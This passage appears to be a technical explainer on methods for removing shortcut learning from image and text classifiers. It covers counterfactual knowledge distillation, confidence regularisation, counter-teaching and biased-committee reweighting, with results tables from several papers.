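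$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_m P(y\mid m)\,P(m\mid x)$$

A teacher that learns $P(y\mid m)$ from the notes alone can't use the lake, because the notes don't mention it. It can learn these probabilities from the notes for the 950 aligned photographs if they cover the kinds of bill and feet that appear later. The student then receives only the photographs and learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

For this to work, the notes must contain everything in the photograph that is relevant to the label, without revealing the shortcut. A note that the bird is swimming, for example, would reveal the water. The relationship between the notes and the label must also be the same wherever the student is used.

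Even then, the student still matches only the teacher's outputs, so it learns about bills and feet from aligned photographs only where the notes leave the teacher's prediction uncertain. Writing the notes also takes much more of an expert's time than judging a few altered pictures, because every training image needs them.

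## How can a teacher correct a finished model with altered images?

A teacher can judge counterfactual images, which are altered to reveal what a finished student relies on, instead of annotating every training image. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach, and Bender and colleagues extended it in October 2025. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to other signals.) Nobody has to know the shortcut in advance, because the edits that change the student's answer expose it.

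"Distillation" is a loose name for this method, since the student is trained only on more labelled images, not on the teacher's probabilities or features. The method greatly improved several students trained on small, heavily biased datasets, but in most of those tests the teacher had been trained on data without the shortcut.

### One photograph through the loop

Suppose a student has learned to recognise blond hair from celebrity photographs in which nearly all the blond people are women and nearly all the others are men. The student relies mostly on gender. It correctly labels a photograph of a blond woman "blond".

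1. The generator changes the photograph as little as possible until the student answers "not blond". Because the student relies on gender, it is enough to remove the makeup and make the jaw heavier. The hair stays blond.
2. The teacher compares the two pictures and checks whether the core feature, hair colour, has really changed. It hasn't, so the teacher rejects the new picture.
3. The rejected picture keeps the original label, "blond", and joins the training data as a photograph of a blond man.
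4. After many photographs have gone through these steps, the student trains on the enlarged dataset, and the loop can start again.

If the correction works, the easiest way to change the student's answer is to darken the hair, and the teacher accepts the result. In examples from Bender and colleagues, the generator added or removed makeup before the correction and changed the hair colour afterwards.

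The loop can rebalance a dataset quickly. If each of the 950 aligned bird photographs yields one rejected picture with the background swapped, the number of conflicting examples rises from 50 to 1,000. The new pictures also show as many different birds as the aligned photographs, whereas giving extra weight to the 50 conflicting photographs only repeats the same 50 birds.

Altering the pixels directly wouldn't work, because faint noise that people can't see is often enough to change a network's answer. The 2023 version therefore used a generative model $g$, which turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture. It finds the list that reproduces the original photograph and then adjusts it in small steps:

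$$z \leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z f_c\big(g(z)\big)$$

Here $f_c$ is the student's probability for the new answer $c$, and $\eta$ is the step size. Each step makes the new answer more likely, while $g$ keeps the picture realistic. Bender and colleagues continued until the student gave the new answer a probability of 80%, because training on pictures that barely change its answer would correct it little.

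The 2025 version uses a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise, and a search procedure called SCE (Smooth Counterfactual Explorer). SCE makes several pictures from each photograph. It is designed to change one feature at a time and blocks changes it has already made, so that different pictures can expose different shortcuts.

### Which pictures go back into the data?

Descriptions of the method differ on which altered pictures join the training data. In the 2023 paper, all of them do, with the old label if the teacher rejects the picture and the new label if the teacher accepts it. The main text of the 2025 paper describes the same procedure, but its step-by-step algorithm and its rule for model teachers add only the rejected pictures.

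The 2025 results probably came from the rejected-only version. Delzer and Bender, who both worked on the 2025 paper, describe that version in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) and report the same average scores for the method as the 2025 paper on all five datasets. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) also returns the rejected pictures to the training data with their original labels.

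The accepted images are better left out because adding them would strengthen the correlation that the method is meant to break. A student that relies on gender won't change its answer when only the hair changes, so an accepted image is usually another aligned example in which both hair and gender have changed, such as a blond woman turned into a dark-haired man.

### Who can be the teacher?

A human teacher looks at pairs of pictures on a screen and accepts or rejects each pair. Delzer and Bender generated four pictures from each of 1,000 images, and judging all 4,000 at five seconds each would take about five and a half hours. The 2023 paper includes a quicker option, which groups similar changes on a map so that a person can draw a box around a whole cluster and reject it.

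An oracle teacher is a model trained on data without the spurious correlation. It rejects a picture if it disagrees with the student's new answer. A mask teacher is a simple program that has an outline of the core feature. It compares the original $x$ with the altered picture $\tilde x$ by computing

$$\sum_j M_j\,|x_j-\tilde x_j|$$

where $M_j$ is $+1$ for pixels inside the outline and $-1$ for the rest. If the hair pixels change by a total of 30 and the others by 120, the result is −90 and the program rejects the picture. This rule is crude, because a faint change to a large background can outweigh a strong change to a small object.

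Bender and colleagues compared these teachers on Square, a set of computer-generated images that each show a small square on a plain background. The task is to tell whether the square is dark or bright, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. After one round, the oracle had improved the student most, but the human and mask teachers also helped. A fourth teacher, which accepted or rejected images at random, reduced the student's accuracy to chance.

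Bender and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from the additional pictures. The results with a random teacher show that wrong labels are harmful, but a teacher that rejects every altered picture would be a more demanding comparison. When a student relies almost entirely on the shortcut, the teacher should reject most of its altered pictures, so keeping every original label might work nearly as well without a teacher. That rule would probably have made more mistakes in this test than on the more biased datasets, because the correlation here was fairly weak (0.6, or about 80% aligned images).

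There is little evidence from human teachers. The 2025 paper tests them only on Square, which requires no expertise. The 2023 paper also tested them on celebrity photographs in which a slight change in brightness predicted hair colour perfectly. A person judging pairs and a person judging clusters both did about as well as the oracle.

Most of the remaining results use oracles, which Bender and colleagues chose because they make large experiments practical and repeatable. The 2023 paper acknowledges that anyone with enough data to train an oracle should train the final model on that data instead. The oracle is therefore a stand-in for an expert, and its results apply to experts only if they can judge artificial pictures about as reliably.

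### Choosing a model when the validation images are biased

Someone also has to decide when to stop correcting the student. Because validation images often contain the same shortcut as the training images, Bender and colleagues don't rely on accuracy. They generate altered versions of the validation images and measure how often the teacher accepts them:

$$\text{feedback accuracy}=\frac{\text{altered validation images accepted}}{\text{all altered validation images}}$$

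Suppose the teacher accepts 10 of 200 altered pictures before the correction and 160 afterwards. Feedback accuracy rises from 5% to 80%, which suggests that the student's answer now usually depends on the core feature.

In the 2023 test with altered brightness, feedback accuracy moved in the same direction as accuracy on unbiased test images, while validation accuracy moved in the opposite direction. The result was similar in a test on images of colorectal tissue, where the shortcut was the strength of a purple stain. Feedback accuracy peaked at the same point as test accuracy, but validation accuracy didn't.

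This measure doesn't need group labels or conflicting validation images. However, the teacher has to judge a new set of pictures for every version of the student. The measure also depends on the generator. If the generator never alters the background, the teacher may accept nearly every picture even though the student still relies on the background.

### Results on five datasets

The main comparison includes Square and four harder datasets. Two use CelebA photographs. In Blond, the task is the usual hair-colour one, and the shortcut is gender. In Smiling, the task is to recognise a smile, and the shortcut is the opacity of a copyright tag in the corner. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue, some of it cancerous, and the shortcut is a colour difference between hospitals.

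The fifth dataset has the most realistic shortcut, because nobody planted or strengthened it. It contains 1,507 images of follicles from rat ovaries, which laboratories count to test whether a chemical harms reproduction. A "growing" follicle has more layers of granulosa cells than a "primordial" one, but it also tends to be larger:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Primordial | 776 | 155 |
| Growing | 117 | 459 |

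The 2023 project began with a follicle detector that performed well on test images. Heatmaps suggested that it wasn't using the cell layers but didn't show what it used instead. When the researchers generated altered images for a classifier of the same follicles, the follicles changed in size. A rule based only on size would be right on 82% of the follicle images. The researchers then acted as the teacher themselves, for three rounds of 100 images each. After that, the generator attempted to turn a growing follicle into a primordial one by removing granulosa cells. The researchers had no unbiased follicle data at the time, so they couldn't measure the improvement.

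The 2025 comparison used 1,000 images for each of the other four datasets. The shortcut matched the label in 98% of them, which left only eight training images in each conflicting group, according to Delzer and Bender. The measure is average group accuracy, the unweighted average across the four groups, so a model that relies only on the shortcut scores 50%.

Three of the rival methods appear here for the first time. Diffusion augmentation makes random changes to the training images, without using the student model to choose them. P-ClArC finds the direction in a network's features that represents the shortcut and removes it, and RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to that direction.

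| Average group accuracy | Square | Blond | Smiling | Follicles | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 51.1% | 72.7% | 51.3% | 65.9% | 55.3% |
| Diffusion augmentation | 54.9% | 72.7% | 63.1% | 65.9% | 55.3% |
| GroupDRO | 61.3% | 73.0% | 56.3% | 79.2% | 72.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 52.1% | 77.5% | 53.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| P-ClArC | 78.6% | 74.4% | 65.9% | 76.6% | 72.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6% | 74.5% | 68.7% | 79.8% | 81.3% |
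| Counterfactual distillation | 94.5% | 79.1% | 79.6% | 83.9% | 78.7% |

Counterfactual distillation came first on every dataset except Camelyon17, where RR-ClArC scored 2.6 points higher. Counterfactual distillation led by about 16 points on Square and 11 on Smiling, but by less than two on Blond. All the other methods except diffusion augmentation used perfect group labels, which counterfactual distillation doesn't need, but none of them had an oracle.

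Counterfactual distillation's lead over last-layer retraining on follicles may be smaller than it looks. When Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison, last-layer retraining scored 82.7% instead of 73.3%, only 1.2 points below counterfactual distillation. The test set has about 150 images, so one or two of them could account for that 1.2-point gap.

Delzer and Bender also report worst-group accuracy, which is less favourable to the method:

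| Worst-group accuracy | Square | Blond | Smiling | Follicles | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1.8% | 38.2% | 7.3% | 48.1% | 9.2% |
| GroupDRO | 50.3% | 39.4% | 4.8% | 66.7% | 53.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 4.8% | 35.8% | 34.1% | 70.8% | 23.0% |
| P-ClArC | 37.3% | 38.8% | 27.6% | 66.7% | 62.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 53.6% | 55.8% | 32.6% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| Counterfactual distillation | 88.3% | 52.1% | 51.2% | 66.7% | 45.9% |

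By this measure, it leads only on Square and Smiling. On Camelyon17, it trails three other methods and is wrong on more than half of the images in its worst group, even though its average accuracy is 78.7%.

Delzer and Bender went through the loop only once and retrained only the student's last layer. Their correction was therefore much like retraining the last layer on a small balanced set of real pictures, except that they had thousands of generated pictures available instead. The student's features must already have contained much of the information it needed, as Kirichenko and colleagues found for ordinary networks.

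### Perfect correlations and a pathology model

The loop can create conflicting examples even when the training data has none. Bender and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation on Square and Smiling, and their method still worked when the shortcut matched the label on every image. Its accuracy was very stable on Square and fairly stable on Smiling. Last-layer retraining and RR-ClArC became much less accurate as the correlation grew stronger, and neither can be used when the correlation is perfect.

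The 2023 paper had found similar results on celebrity photographs with three artificial shortcuts (a copyright tag, a brightness shift and a colour shift). Uncorrected students scored as low as 50% on unbiased test images, and the correction brought them closer to the oracle's 91%.

A perfect correlation is harder for the generator because it learns from the same biased images as the student and has to produce combinations that are missing from them. This may be manageable for a smile and a copyright tag, which occupy different parts of the picture. Separating hair colour from gender may be harder if the training images include no blond men, and neither paper tests that pair of attributes with a perfect correlation.

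At the other extreme, the method also helped when the planted shortcut didn't predict the label at all. Bender and colleagues infer that the teacher corrected other, unknown shortcuts. But the oracle had learned from additional data, so it may instead have made the student better at the task in general.

The method helped less with a large pretrained model. Bender and colleagues tried UNI, a foundation model for pathology images, on the Camelyon17 task. They trained only a new last layer on top of UNI in one version and also fine-tuned UNI in the other.

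| Average group accuracy on Camelyon17 | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
| UNI, new last layer only | 70.6% | 73.6% | 75.2% |
| UNI, fine-tuned | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.6% |

UNI started with much higher accuracy than the small network but gained only 4.6 points with a new last layer and 2.7 when fine-tuned. Both versions finished below the small network, so a strong pretrained model is not necessarily the best starting point for this kind of correction. But this is one task with 1,000 images, so the result is weak evidence about pathology models in general.

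### What happens when the generator fails

The results depend heavily on the image generator. Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with three older methods and measured average group accuracy again:

| Generator | Square | Camelyon17 | Smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | 51.1% | 55.3% | 51.4% |
| ACE | 51.1% | 55.3% | 79.4% |
| DiME | 51.1% | 48.4% | 62.1% |
| FastDiME | 88.1% | 50.8% | 60.6% |
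| SCE | 94.5% | 78.7% | 79.6% |

The generator ACE can miss a shortcut that covers a large area because it keeps the total change in pixels small. It can easily alter a copyright tag but not a whole background. This would explain why ACE matched SCE on Smiling but did not help on Square or Camelyon17, where the shortcut covers the whole image. On Camelyon17, the other two older generators left the student worse than before.

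SCE doesn't always work either. Delzer and Bender tested it on a version of Camelyon17 in which only the cancerous images were unevenly split between hospitals. Average group accuracy stayed at 75.4%, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. GroupDRO raised the same student's worst-group accuracy to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find the cause of SCE's failure. The altered images looked plausible to them, but they aren't pathologists. A hospital could face the same difficulty, since it may not be obvious even to an expert what an altered tissue image should look like.

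SCE is also slow. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, measured its speed at about 0.02 pictures per second on a powerful graphics processor, or one every 50 seconds. At that speed, 4,000 pictures take more than two days. Their replacement, DiDAE, makes about 64 per second and would make the same 4,000 in about a minute.

DiDAE is faster because it doesn't search for each picture step by step. A pretrained model turns the photograph into a list of numbers, which DiDAE breaks into separate directions, ideally one for each visible feature. DiDAE then shifts the list along one direction and turns the result back into a picture. On Square, the correction closed 76% or 83% of the gap between the uncorrected student and perfect accuracy, depending on how DiDAE found the directions, compared with 89% for SCE. But for this test, Bender and Morik used an encoder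 trained to output the true position and brightness of the square and the brightness of the background. Nobody could train such an encoder for an unknown shortcut in real photographs.

Their figures also cast doubt on one earlier result. FastDiME closed 8.8% of the gap in what appears to be the same test on Square, whereas the 2025 figures imply about 76%. The two papers' results for ACE, DiME and SCE agree.

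Bender and Morik also reduce the teacher's work. Because DiDAE uses the same directions for every photograph, a person can judge each direction once instead of judging every picture. With 20 directions, five students to correct and 100 pictures per direction, the number of judgements falls from 10,000 to 20. This works only if the shortcut and the core feature have separate directions, because the teacher could not clearly judge a direction that changes both.

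### Too few examples of one class

A model can also pick up shortcuts because one class has very few examples. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, explain this with an irrelevant feature that is present in half of all images. The probability that it takes the same value in all $n$ examples of the rare class is

$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n=2^{1-n}$$

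With five examples, the probability is 1 in 16, so about 60 of 1,000 independent irrelevant features would match by chance. Examples of the common class can show that such a feature is useless only if it also appears in them, so a copyright tag that is rare in that class would still look informative.

The tests of counterfactual distillation used two celebrity tasks and Camelyon17 with the hospital shortcut removed. This version adds all the altered pictures to the training set, with whatever label the oracle gives them. That makes sense here because a picture that really has changed from the common class to the rare one is a useful new example. The table gives F1 scores (higher is better) for training sets with 30 times as many images of the common class as of the rare one.

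| Method | Smile, 100 rare images | Male, 100 | Camelyon17, 100 | Smile, 200 rare images | Male, 200 | Camelyon17, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced batches | 81.3% | 82.2% | 86.8% | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.5% |
| Focal loss | 80.1% | 84.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 87.3% | 90.9% |
| Counterfactual distillation | 88.4% | 87.0% | 91.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% | 91.5% |

Balanced batches show the network both classes equally often, and focal loss gives more weight to examples that are hard for the network to classify. With 100 rare images, counterfactual distillation beat the better of these two methods by between 2.1 and 7.1 points. With 200, it led by at most 1.4 points, and it had no lead on Camelyon17.

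F1 scores can't show that the method removed shortcuts, although Hackstein and Bender take these gains as evidence that it did. The oracle had learned from better data, and it labelled pictures generated from 1,000 images, so the student may have improved only because it had more examples of the rare class. Hackstein and Bender's formula doesn't show that shortcuts were removed either, because with 100 examples the probability of a perfect match by chance is practically zero. Any shortcuts in these experiments must have come from weaker coincidences or from features that really were more common in one class.

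## What can be done without clean data?

Even without clean data, a model that relies on the shortcut can be a useful teacher. Its correct answers indicate which examples the shortcut is enough to solve, so a student can learn less from those examples or be less confident about them. Methods of this kind have greatly improved accuracy on hard test sets, sometimes without lowering it on ordinary data. But they usually need some correctly labelled examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and when nobody knows what the shortcut is, they also assume that it's easier to learn than the core feature.

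### Building a model that relies on the shortcut

If the shortcut is known, the simplest approach is to limit the bias-only model's input to the shortcut. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) did this for word overlap between the two sentences, the shortcut that HANS tests. Their bias-only model was a small classifier given only measures of overlap, such as the share of the second sentence's words that also appear in the first. For another shortcut, they used a model that was given only the second sentence. Neither model has enough information to do the task properly.

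If the shortcut is unknown, researchers can't choose such inputs, so they limit a general model instead. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) lists four ways to do this: less training data, a smaller model, fewer passes through the data, or a loss that favours examples the model already fits well, as in *Learning from Failure* (2020).

Let $b$ be the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. One method multiplies each example's loss by $1-b$. A product of experts has a similar effect, and both methods waste data. If $b$ is 0.9 on the 950 aligned bird photographs and 0.1 on the 50 conflicting ones, the weights of the 1,000 photographs add up to only 95 + 45 = 140. On MultiNLI, a product of experts lowered ordinary test accuracy by 1.6 points, and Utama and colleagues traced most of the drop to examples that the bias-only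 model could solve.

### Confidence regularisation

Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps every example at full weight but makes the student less certain about those the shortcut can solve:

1. Train a teacher in the ordinary way, with the same architecture as the student.
2. Use the bias-only model to compute $b$ for each training example.
3. Flatten the teacher's probabilities according to $b$.
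4. Train the student to match the flattened probabilities.

If the teacher gives class $j$ a probability of $t_j$, the student's target is

$$S_j=\frac{t_j^{\,1-b}}{\sum_k t_k^{\,1-b}}$$

For a teacher that gives the two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the targets are:

| Bias-only model's probability for the correct label, $b$ | Student's target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
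| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

Raising probabilities to the power $1-b$ is the same as softening them with a temperature of $1/(1-b)$. The method is therefore distillation with a separate temperature for each example, except that the student's probabilities stay at the normal temperature. The temperature is about 1.1 when $b$ is 0.1 and 10 when $b$ is 0.9. A student that becomes confident whenever two sentences share words now has a high loss on most of those pairs.

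Flattening never changes which answer the teacher ranks first. On conflicting examples, where $b$ is low, the method barely flattens the teacher's answer before passing it to the student, even if that answer is wrong. It therefore depends on the teacher having fitted those examples during its own training, perhaps by memorising them.

The results below are for BERT-base, a language model that was standard in 2020:

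| Accuracy | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.3% | 61.1% |
| Distillation without flattening | 84.6% | 64.4% |
| Weighting examples by the flattened probability of the correct label | 84.7% | 65.3% |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.3% | 69.1% |

Confidence regularisation and the product of experts did equally well on HANS (69.1% and 69.2%), but confidence regularisation had the advantage of not lowering accuracy on MultiNLI. About 3 of the 8 points it gained on HANS came from distillation alone, without any information about the shortcut. Confidence regularisation also has no settings to tune, which helps when there are no validation examples on which the shortcut fails. But guessing scores 50% on HANS, so 69.1% is still a weak result.

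The method helped much less on QQP, the task of spotting duplicate questions. Accuracy on the non-duplicate pairs in PAWS, the hard test set, rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%, while the product of experts reached 49.9%. Confidence regularisation kept more accuracy on duplicates (91.0% against 71.0%). Utama and colleagues found that $b$ was above 0.8 for 53% of the QQP training examples, compared with 12% in MultiNLI. Most of the targets were therefore nearly uniform and gave the student little information.

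### When nobody knows the shortcut

In a second paper, *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020), Utama and colleagues replaced the hand-built bias-only model with a copy of the main model trained on a small random subset of the data. They expected a model trained on so little data to learn mostly surface patterns.

To check this, they added a digit to 30% of the MultiNLI training examples. The digit matched the correct label in 60% to 90% of those examples, depending on the experiment. Early in training, the model was right on nearly every test example with a correct digit and wrong on nearly every one with a misleading digit. This confirms that the model learned the shortcut first, but a digit that encodes the label is about as easy to learn as a shortcut can be.

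Not knowing the shortcut made little difference on HANS. Confidence regularisation scored 67.7% with the new bias-only model and 69.1% with the hand-built one. The product of experts scored 68.5% with the new model and 67.9% with the hand-built one.

Performance on ordinary examples fell further on QQP. The F1 score on ordinary duplicate questions was 87.9 before correction. With the product of experts, it fell to 84.3 using the hand-built model and 77.4 using the new one. Utama and colleagues note that the new kind of model is likely to capture several shortcuts at once, so more examples get less weight in training. They tried gradually restoring that weight during training, which raised the F1 score from 77.4 to 80.7 but lowered the score on non-duplicates in PAWS from 69.4 to 59.8.

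### Teaching a student to differ

A bias-only model can also show the student which features to avoid. *Towards Debiasing DNN Models from Spurious Feature Influence* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2022) calls this counter-teaching. The method requires a known shortcut, because every training example needs a label for a protected attribute such as race or gender.

Take the sentence "the situation makes this woman feel irritated", which the model has to classify as angry or joyful. The teacher first learns to reduce each sentence to as many numbers as there are values of the attribute, in this case two for gender. It then learns to predict the emotion from those two numbers alone, so it relies on "woman" and largely ignores "irritated". The student's loss is

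$$L=H(y,q)+\beta_1\,\langle I_T,I_S\rangle+\beta_2\,H\big(y,\ \mathrm{softmax}(\log q+\alpha\log q_T)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the student's probabilities $q$. In the second, $I_T$ and $I_S$ list how much each word contributed to the teacher's and student's predictions. If the teacher's scores for "woman" and "irritated" are 1 and 0 and the student's are 0.5 and 0.5, their dot product is 0.5. It falls to 0 if the student relies only on "irritated". The third term is a product of experts in which $\alpha$ limits the influence of the teacher's probabilities $q_T$.

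In one test, the models used medical survey data to predict who would need a lot of care. The gaps below add together the differences between two groups in true and false positive rates, so smaller is better:

| | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.5% | 0.243 | 0.076 |
| Counter-teaching on race | 84.6% | 0.070 | 0.095 |
| Counter-teaching on race and gender | 84.2% | 0.076 | 0.036 |

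Counter-teaching on race greatly reduced the race gap but slightly widened the gender gap. Du and colleagues suggest that a network that can't use one shortcut may rely more on another. Adding a second teacher for gender fixed this, but someone had to know it was needed.

The penalty on shared features, which is the new part of the method, may matter less than the product of experts it builds on. Used alone, the product of experts gave a race gap of 0.063 with 86.0% accuracy, and the penalty gave 0.078 with 84.3%, though the penalty did better on a different fairness measure. The penalty also has a weakness on tabular data. A feature's contribution can be negative there, so the loss as written keeps falling if the student uses a sensitive feature in the opposite direction to the teacher.

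### Balancing two teachers

Debiasing often lowers accuracy on ordinary data, because the shortcut usually works there. Niu and Zhang (2021) try to avoid this loss of accuracy in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering* by having the student learn from both a biased and a debiased teacher.

They get both from one model that answers questions about pictures. It has an extra branch to capture the shortcut, such as answering "yes" to most questions that begin with "Is". Predictions that include the branch's effect serve as the biased teacher, and predictions with it removed serve as the debiased one. For each training question, the student's target is a mixture:

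$$\text{target}=w\,y+(1-w)\,p_D,\qquad w=\frac{\log p_B(y)}{\log p_B(y)+\log p_D(y)}$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, and $p_B$ and $p_D$ are the biased and debiased teachers' probabilities. The formula for $w$ assumes that each question has a single correct answer. The biased teacher only helps to set $w$, because the true labels are a more accurate source of the knowledge it would provide.

The weight has the same form as the one in Learning from Failure, but here it balances two targets instead of scaling the loss. If the biased teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 95% and the debiased teacher gives it 40%, $w$ is about 0.05 and the student learns almost entirely from the debiased teacher. The debiased teacher's low confidence suggests that the picture doesn't determine the answer.

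Niu and Zhang tested this on VQA-CP v2, where the most common answers differ between training and testing. For example, the usual answer to "what sports" questions is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test. VQA v2 is the ordinary version. These are the results with the strongest debiased teacher they tried:

| Accuracy | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.8% | 63.4% |
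| Debiased teacher | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Student of the debiased teacher only | 59.2% | 59.1% |
| Student with equal weights | 50.7% | 63.8% |
| Student with introspective weights | 60.2% | 62.6% |

The student regained most of the accuracy that its teacher had lost on ordinary questions. With another teacher, the introspective weights made little difference (55.2% and 63.4%, against 55.4% and 62.6% for a student taught only by the debiased teacher). Niu and Zhang say the main limitation is that the result depends heavily on the debiased teacher. They also used an all-or-nothing version of $w$ for weaker teachers, and deciding which teachers are weak requires test data on which the shortcut fails.

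### A committee of biased models

When the shortcut is unknown, a single bias-only model can be unreliable. *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) found that on CelebA, the share of images conflicting with the shortcut among such a model's errors varied widely with its learning rate and random starting weights. The paper's method therefore uses the votes of many small classifiers.

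A feature extractor first learns from the images without labels, which makes it less likely to pick up links between features and labels. The researchers then freeze it and train 40 small classifiers on its features, each with its own random sample of 300 images. Most samples contain few conflicting images, so most of the classifiers learn the shortcut. The main model trains on all the images with the weight

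$$w(x)=\frac{1}{c(x)+0.02}$$

where $c(x)$ is the share of the committee that classifies the image correctly. An image that all 40 get right has a weight of about 1, one that only two get right has a weight of about 14, and one that nobody gets right has a weight of 50.

Each classifier in the committee also learns from the main model by matching its outputs on images outside the classifier's own sample. Once the main model classifies a conflicting image correctly, more of the committee does too, and the image's weight falls, so training shifts to images that are still difficult.

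| Model, all on the same frozen features | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.5% |
| One biased classifier, trained on all the images | 64.1% |
| One biased classifier, trained on a random sample | 72.7% |
| Committee of 40, trained on random samples | 81.3% |
| Committee that also learns from the main model | 85.5% |

Small samples and voting each added nearly 9 points, although the figure for a single classifier on a random sample varied by about 12 points between runs.

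The committee made little difference on the other datasets. On BAR, which contains photographs of actions in typical places, such as diving in water, an ordinary network scored 35.3% on the conflicting images, ordinary training on the frozen features scored 60.9%, and the committee scored 62.0%. The committee gained only 0.6 points on NICO, a set of animal photographs, and lost 0.1 on ImageNet-9, a nine-class version of ImageNet. Most of the improvement over ordinary networks on BAR and NICO therefore came from the features, which for both datasets started from a network already trained on ImageNet.

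The method also used information about the shortcut. For both CelebA and BAR, Kim and colleagues chose its settings and decided when to stop training based on its accuracy on validation images that conflicted with the shortcut.

*Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) supports using several biased classifiers when conflicting examples are very rare. When the shortcut matched the label on 99% of training images, its method averaged 78.2% accuracy over aligned and conflicting images, compared with 70.9% for Learning from Failure and 58.3% for Just Train Twice. When the shortcut matched on 95%, the lead over Learning from Failure was only about one percentage point.

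### When the core feature is easier

All the methods for unknown shortcuts assume that a handicapped model learns the shortcut before the core feature. Recent theory supports this only under certain conditions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that, in a simplified network, the shortcut grows faster early in training if

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

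where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ is the share of aligned examples. With 95% aligned examples, the shortcut has to be at least 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. With 75%, it has to be twice as strong.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that training favours the shortcut in another simple case. The correct label there depends on whether exactly one of two features is present, while the shortcut needs only a linear rule. But the paper calls the general claim that shortcuts are learned faster a "tenuous" basis for correction methods.

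Ordinary training may need no correction if the core feature is stronger than the spurious one. According to *Let Samples Speak* (2025), networks favour the stronger feature and become biased only when that feature is spurious. Correcting a model that is not biased could teach the student the shortcut that the correction was meant to remove. For example, a handicapped teacher trained to classify birds would learn to recognise the birds themselves, and its errors would be birds half hidden by reeds instead of birds on the wrong background. Confidence regularisation would then make the student less certain about clearly visible birds, and reweighting would emphasise the hidden ones, for which the background is the most useful clue.

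In Kim and colleagues' comparison, Learning from Failure scored lower than ordinary training on two datasets, which fits this concern. It scored 85.0% against 88.8% on ImageNet-9, after adjustment for differences in texture, and 40.2% against 42.6% on NICO. These tests don't show which feature the biased model learned, so other explanations are possible.

Even where the shortcut is easier to learn, an example's difficulty is an ambiguous clue, because a photograph can be hard to classify when the background is misleading or when the bird is unclear. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* points out that a single difficulty score can't measure both.

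### When hard examples are mislabelled

A bias-only model also appears to misclassify mislabelled examples. If 5% of the labels in the bird dataset are incorrect, the background rule appears to misclassify about 48 conflicting photographs with correct labels and about 48 aligned photographs with incorrect labels, so half of the extra weight goes to mislabelled photographs.

*Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (Ahn and Yun, 2022) added incorrect labels to two datasets and tested Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and a third method. As the share of incorrect labels grew, all three came to perform worse than ordinary training. Removing suspicious labels first didn't solve the problem, because the standard methods for finding them also discarded many conflicting examples.

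They measure difficulty without using the label. They first train a biased model on the examples with the lowest loss, which are mostly aligned and correctly labelled. They then oversample the examples this model is most uncertain about, and train the final model with a loss that tolerates incorrect labels. On coloured digits with 1% conflicting examples and 10% incorrect labels, accuracy rose from 39.2% with ordinary training to 91.8%. On BAR, it rose from 54.4% to 62.3%.

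Uncertainty works as a signal only if the biased model also uses some of the core feature. A model that uses only the background is as certain about a duck in a meadow as about a sparrow there. In Ahn and Yun's experiments, conflicting examples produced more uncertainty, but they might not with a more strongly biased model.

### When no conflicting examples exist

If the shortcut always matches the label, there are no conflicting examples to emphasise, and reweighting gives every correctly labelled bird photograph the same small weight. With $b$ at 0.99, confidence regularisation turns a teacher's 98% confidence into a target of about 51%, and the background predicts that target as well as the bird does. Counter-teaching has a related problem when every sentence about a woman is angry. A teacher that learns to detect women can then use "irritated" as a clue, and the student learns to avoid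 this core feature as well as the shortcut.

Mislabelled examples make this worse, because they are the only ones left to emphasise. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) tested Learning from Failure on images of digits where every digit of a class had the same colour and 1% of the images had random labels. The method collapsed after a few training steps and did not recover.

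Newer methods still need conflicting examples. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) trains its bias-only model on generated images that contain the shortcut. This should stop the model from memorising the rare conflicting photographs and classifying them correctly, which would hide them. One version then labels a real training image as conflicting if the model misclassifies it, and passes the resulting groups to GroupDRO. This still requires some conflicting images among the real ones. BAR's original training set had none, and Kim and colleagues changed it so that 1% of the images were conflicting.

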